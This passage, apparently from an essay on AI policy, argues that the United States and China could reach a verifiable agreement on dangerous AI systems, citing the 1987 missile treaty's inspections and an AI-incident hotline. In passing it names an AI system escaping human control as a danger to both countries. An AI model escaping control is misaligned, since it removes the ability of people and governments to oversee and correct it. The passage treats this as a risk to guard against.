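The United States and China would still need an agreement if a particular kind of system were dangerous no matter who built it. They would not need to trust each other much. In 1987, while still Cold War rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. An AI system that escaped human control would also endanger Chinese leaders, so they have their own reason to want limits. The White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The two governments could use the reports to work out which dangers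 they both recognise, but they would need inspections to verify compliance. They would have to agree on those inspections before the American lead ran out, because after that American developers would have less time to spare for safety reviews.
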